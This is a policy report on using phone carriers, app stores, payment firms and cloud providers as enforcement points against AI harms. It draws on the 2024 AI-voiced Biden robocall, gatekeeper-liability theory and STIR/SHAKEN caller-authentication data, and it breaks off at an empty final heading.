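# Carriers, app stores and clouds as enforcement points for AI harms

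## What is a distribution chokepoint, and which AI harms pass through one?

A distribution chokepoint is an intermediary that much harmful traffic must pass through and that can stop it. An intermediary is a firm that carries, hosts, lists, sells or takes payment for what others make, such as a phone company, an app store, a social network, a cloud provider or a card processor. A government that wants to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can act against the organisations that build AI models, the people who misuse them, or intermediaries. After an AI-generated phone call imitated President Joe Biden in New Hampshire in January 2024, American authorities and private plaintiffs acted against the people behind the call and against intermediaries, and considered acting against the organisations that build AI models.

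### The New Hampshire call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls went out to voters in the state. The calls used an imitation of Biden's voice to tell them to "save your vote for the November election".

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, obtained the participants' emails and payment records, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the sequence almost hour by hour. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on the morning of 20 January. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two recordings made with voice-cloning software on the website of ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 through the payment app Venmo. Kramer had already ordered the calls from Voice Broadcasting Corporation,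 which used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed the calls to Lingo Telecom and other phone companies, which put them onto the public network. Kramer also picked the number that voters would see, which belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name.

Lingo vouched for that number. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the standards by which phone companies digitally sign the caller's number on internet-based calls, the signing company gives each call an attestation level. Level A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has a right to the number, level B means it knows only the customer, and level C means it has no relationship with whoever started the call. Lingo signed 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls at level A. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024) settling the matter, Life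 had certified that it would identify its own customers and check their numbers. Lingo relied on that certification, its past research into Life and 16 years of Life's traffic, and checked nothing further. The FCC said the level A signatures made other phone companies less likely to detect that the calls were spoofed, meaning sent under a false number.

### What happened to each party

ElevenLabs acted quickly once it knew. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reported on 27 January that the company had suspended the user's account. But outsiders had to work out where the recording came from. Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection firm, cut it into 155 pieces and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. ElevenLabs' own detector had rated the phone recording only 2% likely to be synthetic or its own product, but the rating rose to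 84% after Pindrop cleaned up the audio.

No regulator appears to have brought a case against ElevenLabs over the call. One looked possible in principle after February 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, proposed to make suppliers of the "means and instrumentalities" of an impersonation scam liable for it. WilmerHale's *FTC Proposes Rule to Make Impersonating Government Entities and Businesses Unlawful* (2024) quotes the agency chair's example of a developer who knew, or should have known, that scammers would use its software to fake tax officials. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with that provision "at this time". A year later it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability* interprets this as a possibly significant narrowing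 of this kind of liability. ElevenLabs does face a proposed class action, but Lidgett's *Google, Meta Hit With Suits Over Use Of Voices For AI* (2026) describes a complaint about the voices used in training.

Kramer faced three proceedings, lost two and has refused to pay in both. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million for calls that displayed a false number. CyberScoop reported that the FCC set the fine at $1,000 for each of 3,000 spoofed calls, then doubled it because the conduct was egregious. The FCC had confirmed in February 2024 that the federal limits on artificial-voice calls cover AI voices, but it did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking them, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

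State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. He had admitted ordering the calls, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 counts in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). According to Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never gave Biden's name.

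The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and three voters also sued Kramer, who never appeared in the case. In a *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found him liable under federal voting and telephone law and two state election laws, and recommended awarding each voter $7,500. The district judge adopted the report that November. The judgment also bars Kramer from running such calls nationwide. Days later he said he would not pay the voters, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. He has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

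The FCC cannot collect the $6 million from Kramer on its own. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to issue fines without a jury, but only if nobody has to pay until a fresh jury trial in a later enforcement suit, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains. Such suits can succeed, and the Justice Department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man* announced a judgment against another caller who had used false numbers. The government does not appear to have sued Kramer to collect the fine.

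Lingo's case went faster. The FCC sent it a cease-and-desist letter on 6 February 2024, sixteen days after the calls, and in May proposed a $2 million penalty. Lingo told Fortune (2024) that it had no part in producing the calls and had complied with every rule. In August it settled, agreeing to pay $1 million, appoint a compliance officer and adopt new procedures for signing calls. It left the civil suit by agreement the following March. In a consent judgment published by the League of Women Voters (2025), Voice Broadcasting and Life acknowledged that the call could have intimidated voters.

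The carrier, Lingo, was the only party that agreed to pay a regulator. That is some evidence for acting against intermediaries, but it is one case, and a favourable one, because Lingo was an American company with a business to protect and a 16-year relationship with the customer. Neither its settlement nor any later action stopped any of the calls, since voters had received them all before any authority knew about them.

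### The chain from developer to victim

The New Hampshire call used most of the links that an AI harm can pass through.

| Link | What it does | In New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it | ElevenLabs |
| App or service operator | Turns a model into a product that ordinary people can use | ElevenLabs again, through its website |
| Cloud provider or host | Rents out the computers on which a model or app runs, or keeps a website online | Nobody brought a case against one |
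| App store | Lists apps and delivers them to phones | None; the magician used a website |
| Payment firm | Moves money from users to sellers | Venmo, for the $150 |
| Carrier or platform | Carries the call, or shows the post, to its audience | Lingo and other phone companies |
| Victim | Suffers the deception, loss or exposure | The voters, Biden, and the woman whose number Kramer used |

The end user is the person or group that uses the AI tool, and here is usually the wrongdoer. The end user starts the chain of events but isn't part of this line. One company can fill two places in the line, as ElevenLabs did, and several companies can share one place. Voice Broadcasting and Life sat between Kramer and the phone network, and were best placed to see what he was doing. Voice Broadcasting held the audio file and, with his permission, added a sentence at the end telling people how to opt out.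 Lingo's failing concerned only the phone number.

Enforcement can therefore aim at the developer, the distributor (any of the intermediaries in the middle rows) or the user. Each has a weakness. Users are numerous, often anonymous or abroad, and may have no assets to collect. Kramer was easy to find and confessed, but he still has not paid. Developers are few, but their control depends on how they release a model. ElevenLabs could suspend an account because its software ran on a service it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off users this way, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them on their own machine.

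Developers also do less than they could. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it examined took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Senator Maggie Hassan drew on that work in letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), which ask ElevenLabs and others how they confirm that a speaker has consented. She noted that most of the products only had users declare that they had the right to clone a voice. Lingo had accepted a similar assurance from Life.

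Distributors are easier to find than users and closer to the victim than developers, but they usually didn't commit the wrong themselves. A law that holds them responsible anyway imposes gatekeeper liability, a legal duty on an intermediary to prevent wrongs that others commit through its service.

### What a distributor can be made to do

Such a duty can require four different things: identifying customers, screening in advance, removing material on notice, and paying for losses.

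A duty to verify who customers are before serving them, and to keep records, is usually called know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking. American phone companies already have such a duty. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which proposes stricter rules, says the company where a call starts must already know its customers and exercise due diligence. Companies further along must take reasonable steps to check their upstream provider, the phone company from which they receive a call. KYC does not itself block anything, but it gives investigators a name and may deter people who don't want to be identified.

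Screening means inspecting traffic, apps or customers before letting them through. App stores do it when they review a submission, and phone companies do it when their software flags a suspicious calling pattern. Screening is the only one of the four that could have stopped the Biden recording before it reached anyone's phone. It also carries the greatest risk of overblocking, which is blocking lawful people, apps, calls or speech along with harmful ones. The FCC's rules guard against an extreme case of this by barring phone companies from blocking a call to the emergency number 911 unless they know "without a doubt" that the call is unlawful.

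Under notice and takedown, a platform must remove material after a valid complaint but need not search for it. Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* describes a federal law that, from May 2026, makes platforms liable if they fail to remove intimate images shortly after a victim asks. Such rules often include a safe harbour, which legally protects intermediaries that meet set conditions. Removal on notice suits an image that stays online for months, but it is useless against a phone call that ends before anyone can complain.

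A duty to pay lets the intermediary choose how to prevent harm and makes it pay if that method fails. Mufarrige (2026), in *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, cites Paddle, a payment processor that paid $5 million to settle FTC allegations that it had facilitated tech-support scams. A penalty differs from compensation, however. Lingo's $1 million was a civil penalty set by negotiation, and it would not have been larger if more voters had believed the call.

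### Four harms and how far each depends on intermediaries

The evidence on chokepoints covers voice fraud, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and the training of powerful models by foreign customers. These harms differ in whether they must pass through an intermediary, how many rival firms could carry them instead, and whether the firm carrying them can recognise them.

Voice fraud over the telephone has to pass through a carrier. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) cites an FBI figure of $893 million lost to AI-related scams in 2025, though that total is not limited to voice scams. But a call can enter the network through any of a great many companies. Lingo completed 3,978 of the 9,581 calls that Kramer's contractors started, and the FCC describes Life sending traffic to "originating providers", in the plural.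 If Lingo had refused, Life could probably have used another provider. The share of blocked activity that continues through another route is called displacement. One comment quoted in the FCC's 2026 proposal predicts it, saying that bad actors "will exploit call origination points with the weakest protections". The victim's own phone company is the only carrier that a scammer cannot route around, but it knows the least about who is calling. Caller authentication is meant to close that gap.

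Some voice fraud does not pass through the phone network. Hassan's letter describes romance scammers who use AI voices on dating apps and social media. It also describes a Hong Kong bank manager who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after a cloned voice impersonated a client. In a case like that, the bank is the last firm able to stop the loss.

Sexual deepfakes depend on more kinds of intermediary, but none is indispensable. Many come from nudify apps, which use AI to make sexual images of a real person from an ordinary photograph. The makers of these apps want paying customers, so they need app stores, advertising, search results, web hosts and card payments. Pictures that spread widely usually do so on a large platform. A store or platform can also recognise the product more easily than a phone company can recognise a lie. Enforcement through these intermediaries is weakest in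 small private cases. A schoolboy who makes an image of a classmate with an open-weight model on his own computer, and shows it around on his phone, doesn't use an app store, payment firm or public platform.

Cyberattacks cross networks too, but they are harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic, much of which is encrypted. Attackers can also route them through hijacked machines. A cloud provider or AI company may notice a customer using its systems to prepare an attack, but if the attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, nobody in the chain sees the preparation.

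Foreign training of powerful models differs from the other harms because nothing travels to a victim. Governments worry about who acquires the capability, and the intermediary supplies the large amounts of computing power that a developer without its own chips must rent. This rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processors, storage and networks from a cloud provider. Few firms can supply it on the scale that the largest training runs need, and an order of that size is hard to overlook. The cloud therefore looks like a better chokepoint than the phone network, provided that the seller can find out who the customer really is and that the customer cannot buy the chips instead.

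## When does it make sense to hold an intermediary responsible for other people's wrongs?

Being easy to find and able to pay is not enough to justify holding a firm responsible for what its customers do. Lawyers and economists worked on this question long before AI, mostly with accountants, employers and internet providers in mind. Much of the later argument starts from *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), which asks when the law should impose liability on gatekeepers, private parties who can disrupt a wrong by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by refusing to approve false accounts.

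### Kraakman's four conditions

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability appropriate:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Intermediaries have too little private incentive to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
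4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties, because a firm that has to police its customers will treat all of them with more suspicion.

The New Hampshire call largely meets the first two conditions, since Kramer has not paid and Lingo had little commercial reason to question an old customer. It fails the third, because no single carrier could have reliably stopped the calls. This matters a great deal when the wrong is deliberate. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, concludes that gatekeeping then depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". A seller refused by the card networks probably has fewer alternatives than a caller refused by one phone company. Sometimes the intermediary disappears. Zittrain observed that Grokster's loss in the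 Supreme Court had no practical effect on the use of file-sharing software like its own, because newer versions needed no central service.

The cost of detection depends on what the gatekeeper has to judge. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away people who fail a simple check; chaperones, who know a client well enough to supervise complicated conduct; and whistleblowers, who report suspected wrongs to the authorities. An app store that refuses anything advertised as a nudify app acts as a bouncer. A phone company that had to decide whether a recorded political message was deceptive would need to be a chaperone, but it lacks the close relationship that role requires.

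### The case for making internet providers pay

Lichtman and Posner (2004) applied this kind of reasoning to computer viruses and worms in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*. They thought it was a mistake that American internet providers were largely immune from liability for malicious code on their networks.

An intermediary such as a retailer need not be liable for its delivery driver's accidents if the driver is easy to identify and rich enough to pay for them. The two can settle by contract who inspects the van and who bears the risk, so it matters little which of them the law holds liable. It matters more if the driver has no money, if nobody can identify him, or if the two cannot bargain effectively. If he has no money, for example, the retailer can leave the liability with him, and victims may not be fully compensated.

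Virus writers are an extreme version of the penniless driver. They make themselves hard to trace, and a single attack can cause more damage than almost anyone could pay for. Providers could agree by contract to compensate each other for attacks by their subscribers, but Lichtman and Posner thought there were too many firms to keep such agreements up to date.

Two further considerations then affect whether the intermediary should pay. The first is how much control it has. An internet provider can compare a customer's traffic with past patterns, much as a bank watches for unusual card spending, and can slow or disconnect a machine that suddenly sends out many copies of the same code. The second is what economists call the activity level. A firm that has to pay for harm will raise its prices and sell less, even if it can't prevent any of that harm. Lichtman and Posner rested their case mainly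 on control, because higher prices would also drive away subscribers whose presence online benefits other people.

They did not think control was enough by itself to justify liability. For example, a phone company could deter crank calls by watching calling patterns more closely, but they doubted that holding it liable would be a good idea, because of privacy concerns and because the company would interfere with a sizeable share of legitimate calls. Fraudulent calls harm their victims far more than crank calls do, so the balance may be different for AI-voiced fraud, although the risk to legitimate calls remains.

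Lichtman and Posner also wanted courts to be sceptical of firms that arrange not to know. They cite taxi businesses that make each cab a separate company so that the parent can disclaim responsibility. A phone company that accepts a customer's assurance without checking further has a somewhat similar excuse.

Liability for providers could also make users careless about their own security. Lichtman and Posner reply that the law does not excuse drivers just because pedestrians can look before crossing; it adjusts liability so that both take care. Spier and Van Loo (2025) also use economics to look for a way to hold platforms accountable while preserving their benefits. They think this is more urgent because AI creates unpredictable opportunities for bad actors.

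### Why an intermediary may block too much

The main objection predates Lichtman and Posner's essay. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, Hamdani (2002) argued that an internet provider will remove too much if it pays for all the harm its users do but receives only a small part of the value of their lawful activity.

In Assaf Hamdani's example, a website owner posts photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the owner, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing one does 1,000 of harm. Two screening tools each cost 20 per photograph. Tool A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. Tool B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones. A hosting company stores the photographs for a fixed fee and must pay for every infringement it misses.

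| Screening | Net value to society per photograph | Cost to the host per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Tool A | 120 | 70 |
| Tool B | 110 | 60 |

Society does best with tool A, because the few extra infringements tool B catches matter less than the lawful photographs it removes. But the host prefers tool B, because its fee stays the same however many lawful photographs disappear.

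In principle, the owner could pay the host to use Tool A, which is worth 20 more to the owner and costs the host only 10 more. Hamdani gives several reasons why this often fails. Customers can't easily see how a provider screens. Microsoft's Hotmail service, for example, blocked some outgoing messages for months before users learned it was deliberate. A provider that promises light screening also gives evidence to anyone who later sues it for negligence. Competition helps a little, but people choose a provider mainly for price and quality. Students, for example, do not choose a university for its internet filter.

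Overblocking is a smaller problem where the intermediary shares in its users' revenue. Hamdani's example is an auction site, which loses a commission whenever it removes a lawful item. An app store that takes a share of sales is in a similar position. But the commission also gives the store a reason to keep a harmful app that sells well, which makes some outside pressure more necessary.

Responding to Hamdani, Lichtman and Posner point out that sellers in most markets receive only part of the value of what they sell. They think the real problem is that merchants, friends and others benefit from a subscriber's presence online without paying for it. They would offer a tax break or subsidy to people who might otherwise give up their connection and leave the provider's liability unchanged, just as nobody suggests suspending the health code for restaurants because they bring customers to neighbouring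 shops.

This answer works better for internet connections than for individual photographs or apps. A subsidy can keep a hesitant subscriber online, but it doesn't help a developer when a store removes their lawful app by mistake. Viruses are also an unusually easy case, because few people have a lawful reason to spread one. Hamdani's objection is much stronger where lawful and unlawful material look alike.

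### Four standards of liability

How an intermediary responds depends on what a victim or regulator must prove before it has to pay.

| Standard | When the intermediary pays | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Never, for the wrongs that the immunity covers | It acts only where its own business benefits |
| Liability on knowledge | When it knew of the wrong, or had reason to know, and did nothing | It removes material after complaints and may avoid looking for more |
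| Negligence, or failure of due diligence | When it took less than reasonable care | It adopts the checks that courts or regulators expect |
| Strict liability | Whenever the wrong occurs | It screens whenever screening costs less than paying |

According to Perry and Zarsky, American defamation law traditionally did not hold telephone companies liable for what they transmitted, held bookshops liable only if they knew or had reason to know that material was defamatory, and held newspapers strictly liable. Zittrain recounts how badly these distinctions worked online. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop and found it not liable for a newsletter it had no reason to know was defamatory. In 1995 another court applied the stricter newspaper rule to CompuServe's rival Prodigy, even though Prodigy had done more to police its service by screening messages to keep it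 suitable for families. Congress overrode that decision in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives online services broad immunity for what their users post.

Rustad and Koenig (2005), in *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, criticized courts for stretching this immunity until providers had no duty to limit even continuing harm, and proposed a limited duty of care to remove or block it. But immune firms do sometimes act. A reply to Lichtman and Posner announced on Technology Liberation Front (2012) argues that they overlooked the informal rules by which internet providers discipline each other, and the Mercatus Center notes that providers warned customers about infected computers although the law did not require it and the warnings cost money. This is reasonable evidence that firms will act against malware, which is a nuisance to the providers themselves, but weaker evidence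 that a store will act against a nudify app, which may bring it revenue and harm only people outside the transaction.

Liability that depends on knowledge takes little effort to comply with, because the victim does the searching, but it gives intermediaries a reason to stay ignorant. One remedy is to require them to act on suspicion. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal under which financial gatekeepers would have to report suspicions about their clients and would gain immunity for doing so in good faith. Such a rule is harder to evade through what the article calls a "head-in-the-sand" approach. Knowledge rules can also encourage providers to remove too much. Hamdani notes that American law effectively protects providers from suits by users whose material they wrongly take down, so a provider risks liability for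 leaving a lawful photograph up after a complaint and almost none for deleting it. The Supreme Court has since narrowed copyright liability for ordinary internet access, as International Center for Law & Economics' *Decorative Safe Harbors* explains.

Under a negligence rule, a court decides how much care was reasonable, or a regulator specifies it in advance. The FCC's requirement that phone companies take reasonable steps to check their upstream providers is one example. Negligence rules reduce the pressure to overblock, because a firm that has done the required checks is not liable for harms they miss. But the court or regulator needs to know what checks cost and how well they work, and the firm has less reason to invent better ones.

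Strict liability avoids that problem by letting the firm choose its method. But it can backfire if a firm's search for wrongs produces evidence against the firm itself. Kraakman's 1998 survey describes mixed rules as a solution, such as combining strict liability with a legal privilege for the results of internal audits, or with a separate penalty for failing to monitor. For securities fraud, *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2001) proposed removing gatekeepers' due-diligence defence but letting them limit their liability to a percentage of the damages, with the percentage disclosed beforehand.

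Hamdani considered lowering the penalty, and his figures show that whether this helps depends on how the host is paid. A host on a fixed fee never chooses tool A. It uses tool B if the penalty for each missed infringement is above about 333, and below that it stops screening. A host that takes a 30% commission on each photograph's value also prefers tool B at the full penalty of 1,000, where tool B costs it 69 and tool A costs 73. At a penalty of 500, tool A costs it 48, tool B 49 and no screening 50, so it chooses tool A, which is best for society. These costs are so close that a legislator would need to know a good deal about the business to set the right penalty.

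### A rough test for a duty

As an illustration, a duty on an intermediary pays if

H × c × (1 − d) > F + K

H is the harm that passes through the gatekeeper, c is the share the duty catches, and d is the share displaced. F is the cost of wrongful blocks, and K is the cost of compliance. H should include only harm that would remain after penalties on wrongdoers and the intermediary's voluntary efforts, because counting harm they already prevent would overstate the duty's benefit.

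The terms on the left multiply, so a duty that is easy to evade prevents little harm even if the catch rate is high. If a carrier blocks 90% of scam calls but 80% of the blocked calls then arrive through another carrier, total harm falls by only 18%.

The same test applies to Hamdani's photographs. Suppose the expected harm is 100 per photograph. Tool A prevents 50 of it and costs 30, including screening and, as Hamdani counts it, the value of every photograph removed. Tool B prevents 60 and costs 50. Both pass, but tool A has a net gain of 20 and tool B only 10, so a duty can pass the test and still be worse than an available alternative. Tool A is also less sensitive to displacement. If costs stay the same, it remains worthwhile until 40% of the blocked infringement reappears elsewhere, compared with about 17% for tool B.

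F is the hardest term to express in money. A developer's lost sales are fairly easy to estimate, but it is hard to put a price on a political message that a carrier wrongly blocks the day before an election. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) criticises the tradition that follows Kraakman for treating the people on the other side of the gate as sources of misconduct and paying little attention to their rights, including free expression and privacy.

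### Why accurate screening can produce mostly false alarms

The number of wrongful blocks depends on both how accurate the screening is and how rare the harmful cases are. Suppose an app store lists 2,000,000 apps, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its screening catches 90% of the harmful apps and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It catches 900 harmful apps and flags 19,990 lawful ones, so only about 4% of its flags are right. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

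The store could have people check each flag before removing anything, which would turn much of F into K. At 15 minutes per app, checking all 20,890 flags would take more than 5,200 hours.

It could also screen a smaller group. Suppose complaints, advertisements and developers' records point to 5,000 suspicious apps, including 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

| What the store screens | Harmful apps caught | Lawful apps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
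|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000,000 apps | 900 | 19,990 | 4% |
| 5,000 suspicious apps | 720 | 42 | 94% |
| The same 5,000, if screening wrongly flags 10% of lawful apps | 720 | 420 | 63% |

Targeting spares nearly all the lawful developers but misses another 180 harmful apps. The last row, where most flags are still correct, is probably more realistic than the one above it, because the screening is more likely to wrongly flag lawful apps that look suspicious enough to enter the group.

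The benefit comes from information that identifies the suspicious group, and different legal duties supply that information in different ways. Under notice and takedown, a victim points to a particular image. Identity checks can reveal that a new app comes from a developer whose previous app the store removed. Wrongdoers will try to stay out of the suspicious group, for instance by describing a nudify app as an ordinary photo editor, so a store that relies on descriptions alone will gradually find fewer such apps.

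## Does caller authentication stop fraudulent and AI-voiced calls?

Caller authentication has made some fraudulent calls easier to trace, but it has not stopped them, and it cannot detect an AI voice. It was designed only to address the problem that callers could display almost any number and the phone company delivering the call could not check it. The STIR/SHAKEN framework lets the company where a call starts pass on what it knows about the caller. This helps only if that company is careful and honest and the information reaches the company delivering the call.

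### One call from start to finish

Suppose a clinic calls a patient who uses a different phone company. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from May, describes what should happen:

1. The clinic's phone company, known as the originating provider, decides which attestation level the call deserves.
2. It creates a small digital token containing its own name, the clinic's number and the level, and signs the token with a private key.
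3. The token travels inside the message that sets up the call, together with the location of a matching public key. Any companies in the middle pass it along.
4. The patient's phone company uses the public key to check who signed the token and whether anyone has altered it.
5. That company decides whether to connect, label or block the call, often with software that also looks at calling patterns.

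To give a call level A, a company must have put the call onto the internet-based network itself, know the customer, and know that the customer has a right to use the number. Level B also requires the company to have put the call onto the network, but not to confirm the customer's right to the number. Level C covers all other calls, such as one that an American company receives from abroad and passes on.

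The clinic easily qualifies for level A if it got its number from the company that signs the call. If it got the number elsewhere, the signing company needs other proof that the clinic may use it. Under the technical standard, each company decides what proof is enough, and some ask for very little. Lingo, for example, accepted a customer's general promise before the New Hampshire call.

The token goes out before the patient's phone rings, so it contains nothing about the voice or the message. A fraudster who rents a number under his own name and plays a cloned voice can get a level A signature without anyone breaking the signing rules.

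Some fraudsters do something similar with SIM boxes, machines that place calls through many mobile SIM cards. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) explains that these calls start inside a carrier's trusted network and so receive level A. The report's data come from Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call-screening software to carriers. In the first half of 2026, TNS (2026) tagged 10–12% of the calls that passed the signature check as unwanted.

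### Who is allowed to sign

A signature is of little use unless the receiving company has reason to trust the signer. The American phone industry runs the system for deciding which signers to trust. Its Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) sets the rules, and a contractor, iconectiv, vets each phone company and gives it a credential. The company can then use the credential to get certificates from any of the 11 certification authorities approved as of April 2026. The certificates expire, so a company has to keep its credential to continue signing.

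STI-GA (2026) reported more than 1,900 authorised companies at the end of 2025, over 550 of which had joined that year. Many probably joined because the FCC had stopped letting companies sign calls with another company's certificate. Under FCC rules that took effect that September (FCC, 2025), a phone company can still hire a contractor to do the technical work, but it must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate. Anyone who checks the signature can see which company was responsible.

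Companies are rarely expelled, except over fees. In 2025 iconectiv revoked the credentials of 99 companies for not paying their fees and of 99 for not supplying the revenue figures that determine the fees. Many later complied and got their credentials back. The FCC says STI-GA has never permanently expelled a company on its own initiative for signing calls improperly. STI-GA replies that it has acted after FCC enforcement, and that companies facing complaints have corrected their practices. The FCC suspects STI-GA is too forgiving and relies too much on formal complaints.

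### Why signatures get lost on the way

The token can travel only on Internet Protocol (IP) networks. Many phone companies still have older switches, which strip the token out. One such switch anywhere along the route removes the signature, even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment. A later company can sign the call again, but only at level C, because it doesn't know who made the call.

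This gap was the most common complaint when the FCC asked the industry how well the system works. Eight of 13 filers raised it, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. TransNexus, which sells authentication software, also told the FCC that some companies deliberately route calls through older networks to "launder" their identity.

Cost is the explanation for many small carriers. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups, argued that the lack of IP connections between carriers undermines the whole caller authentication framework and asked the FCC to do more. Another group proposed requiring every carrier to switch to IP by the end of 2028 or two years after a rule takes effect, whichever is later. In April 2025, the FCC proposed a way to authenticate calls on older networks, but the proposal was still pending a year later.

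The FCC has also proposed banning carriers from deliberately routing calls over older networks, and requiring them to block calls that arrive over IP without a signature. It recognises that a dishonest carrier could get around this by giving up all its IP connections, so that the older network becomes its only route.

### What American law says about AI voices

The law deals with AI voices separately, through a consent rule. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, shortly after the New Hampshire call, the FCC ruled that this includes AI-generated voices, so a caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's prior consent. Recipients who have not consented can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully.

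The ruling made little difference to calls like Kramer's, which played a recording and so already counted as "prerecorded". It matters more for software that holds a live conversation. The FCC does not appear to have withdrawn the ruling, but it now carries less weight in court because the Supreme Court held in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A judge could in principle decide that conversational AI does not use an "artificial" voice, although that would be a strange reading of the word.

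The ruling applies to callers and gives carriers no new way to recognise an AI voice. It is mainly useful against callers who can be found and sued, since fraudsters are unlikely to ask for consent. In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC mentions the artificial-voice rules only to set them aside as "not relevant to the discussion here".

### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus publishes the most regular figures, which cover calls arriving at the phone companies that use its software. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) reports that 44.9% of those calls arrived with a signature. The share fell to 42.3% in April, even though more companies were joining the system. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to routes through older networks.

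It then rose sharply. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) put it at 54.3%, up 5.5 points from June and the highest in more than five years of measurement. It's too early to tell whether this will last, and some of the increase could reflect changes in which companies use TransNexus' software rather than changes in the network.

The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. According to TNS data that GSMA published, 85% of calls exchanged between the largest carriers in 2025 were signed, but only 17.5% of those between small carriers were. The gap had barely narrowed in the first half of 2026, when TNS reported about 85% for the top seven carriers and about 20% for the others. Fraudsters can take advantage of this gap by starting their calls on a small carrier.

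### How often bad calls get the best grade

Fraudulent callers often get level A signatures, but estimates of how often vary widely, partly because each source counts different calls. TransNexus looks at the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they sign. The FCC also quotes figures from Numeracle, a caller-identity company, and from the American Bankers Association.

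| Collector | Calls counted | Share signed at level A |
|---|---|---|
| TransNexus, April 2026 | All calls signed by the ten companies | 63.8% |
| TransNexus, July 2026 | The same, for that month's ten companies | 98.6% |
| Numeracle, filed October 2025 | Illegal calls | 48% |
| American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls faking the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half at level A or B |
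| TNS, first half of 2026 | Confirmed spoofed calls | 17% |

The 98.6% figure is easy to misread because TransNexus ranks companies by the share of their calls that are robocalls. A tiny company can therefore make the list, and the list can change from month to month, which may explain much of the swing between April and July. The TNS figure of 17% is probably the most relevant to whether level A can be trusted, since a spoofed call should almost never qualify for it. Except for the bankers, everyone who collected these figures sells products that address the problem, and the bankers want stricter rules because criminals impersonate them.

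The grades are still somewhat informative. In July, TransNexus classed 1.7% of level A calls, 5.2% of level B calls and 8.7% of level C calls as robocalls. But level A calls are much more common, so they still accounted for more than a third of the robocalls that had a grade.

Some large carriers also sign calls carelessly. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, such as unassigned ones. For other carriers, the figure was 57%. A year later, TNS reported an overall figure of about 1.6%. That would be a large improvement, but the two reports may not have measured the same thing.

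ZipDX, a conference-call company that has pressed the FCC for tougher enforcement, says some carriers also grade calls too low on purpose, because they want less scrutiny. If carriers can deliberately grade calls too high or too low, the name of the signing company may be more useful than the grade it chose. ZipDX suggests letting mobile customers send calls from signers with a bad record straight to voicemail.

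### Whether fraudulent calls have declined

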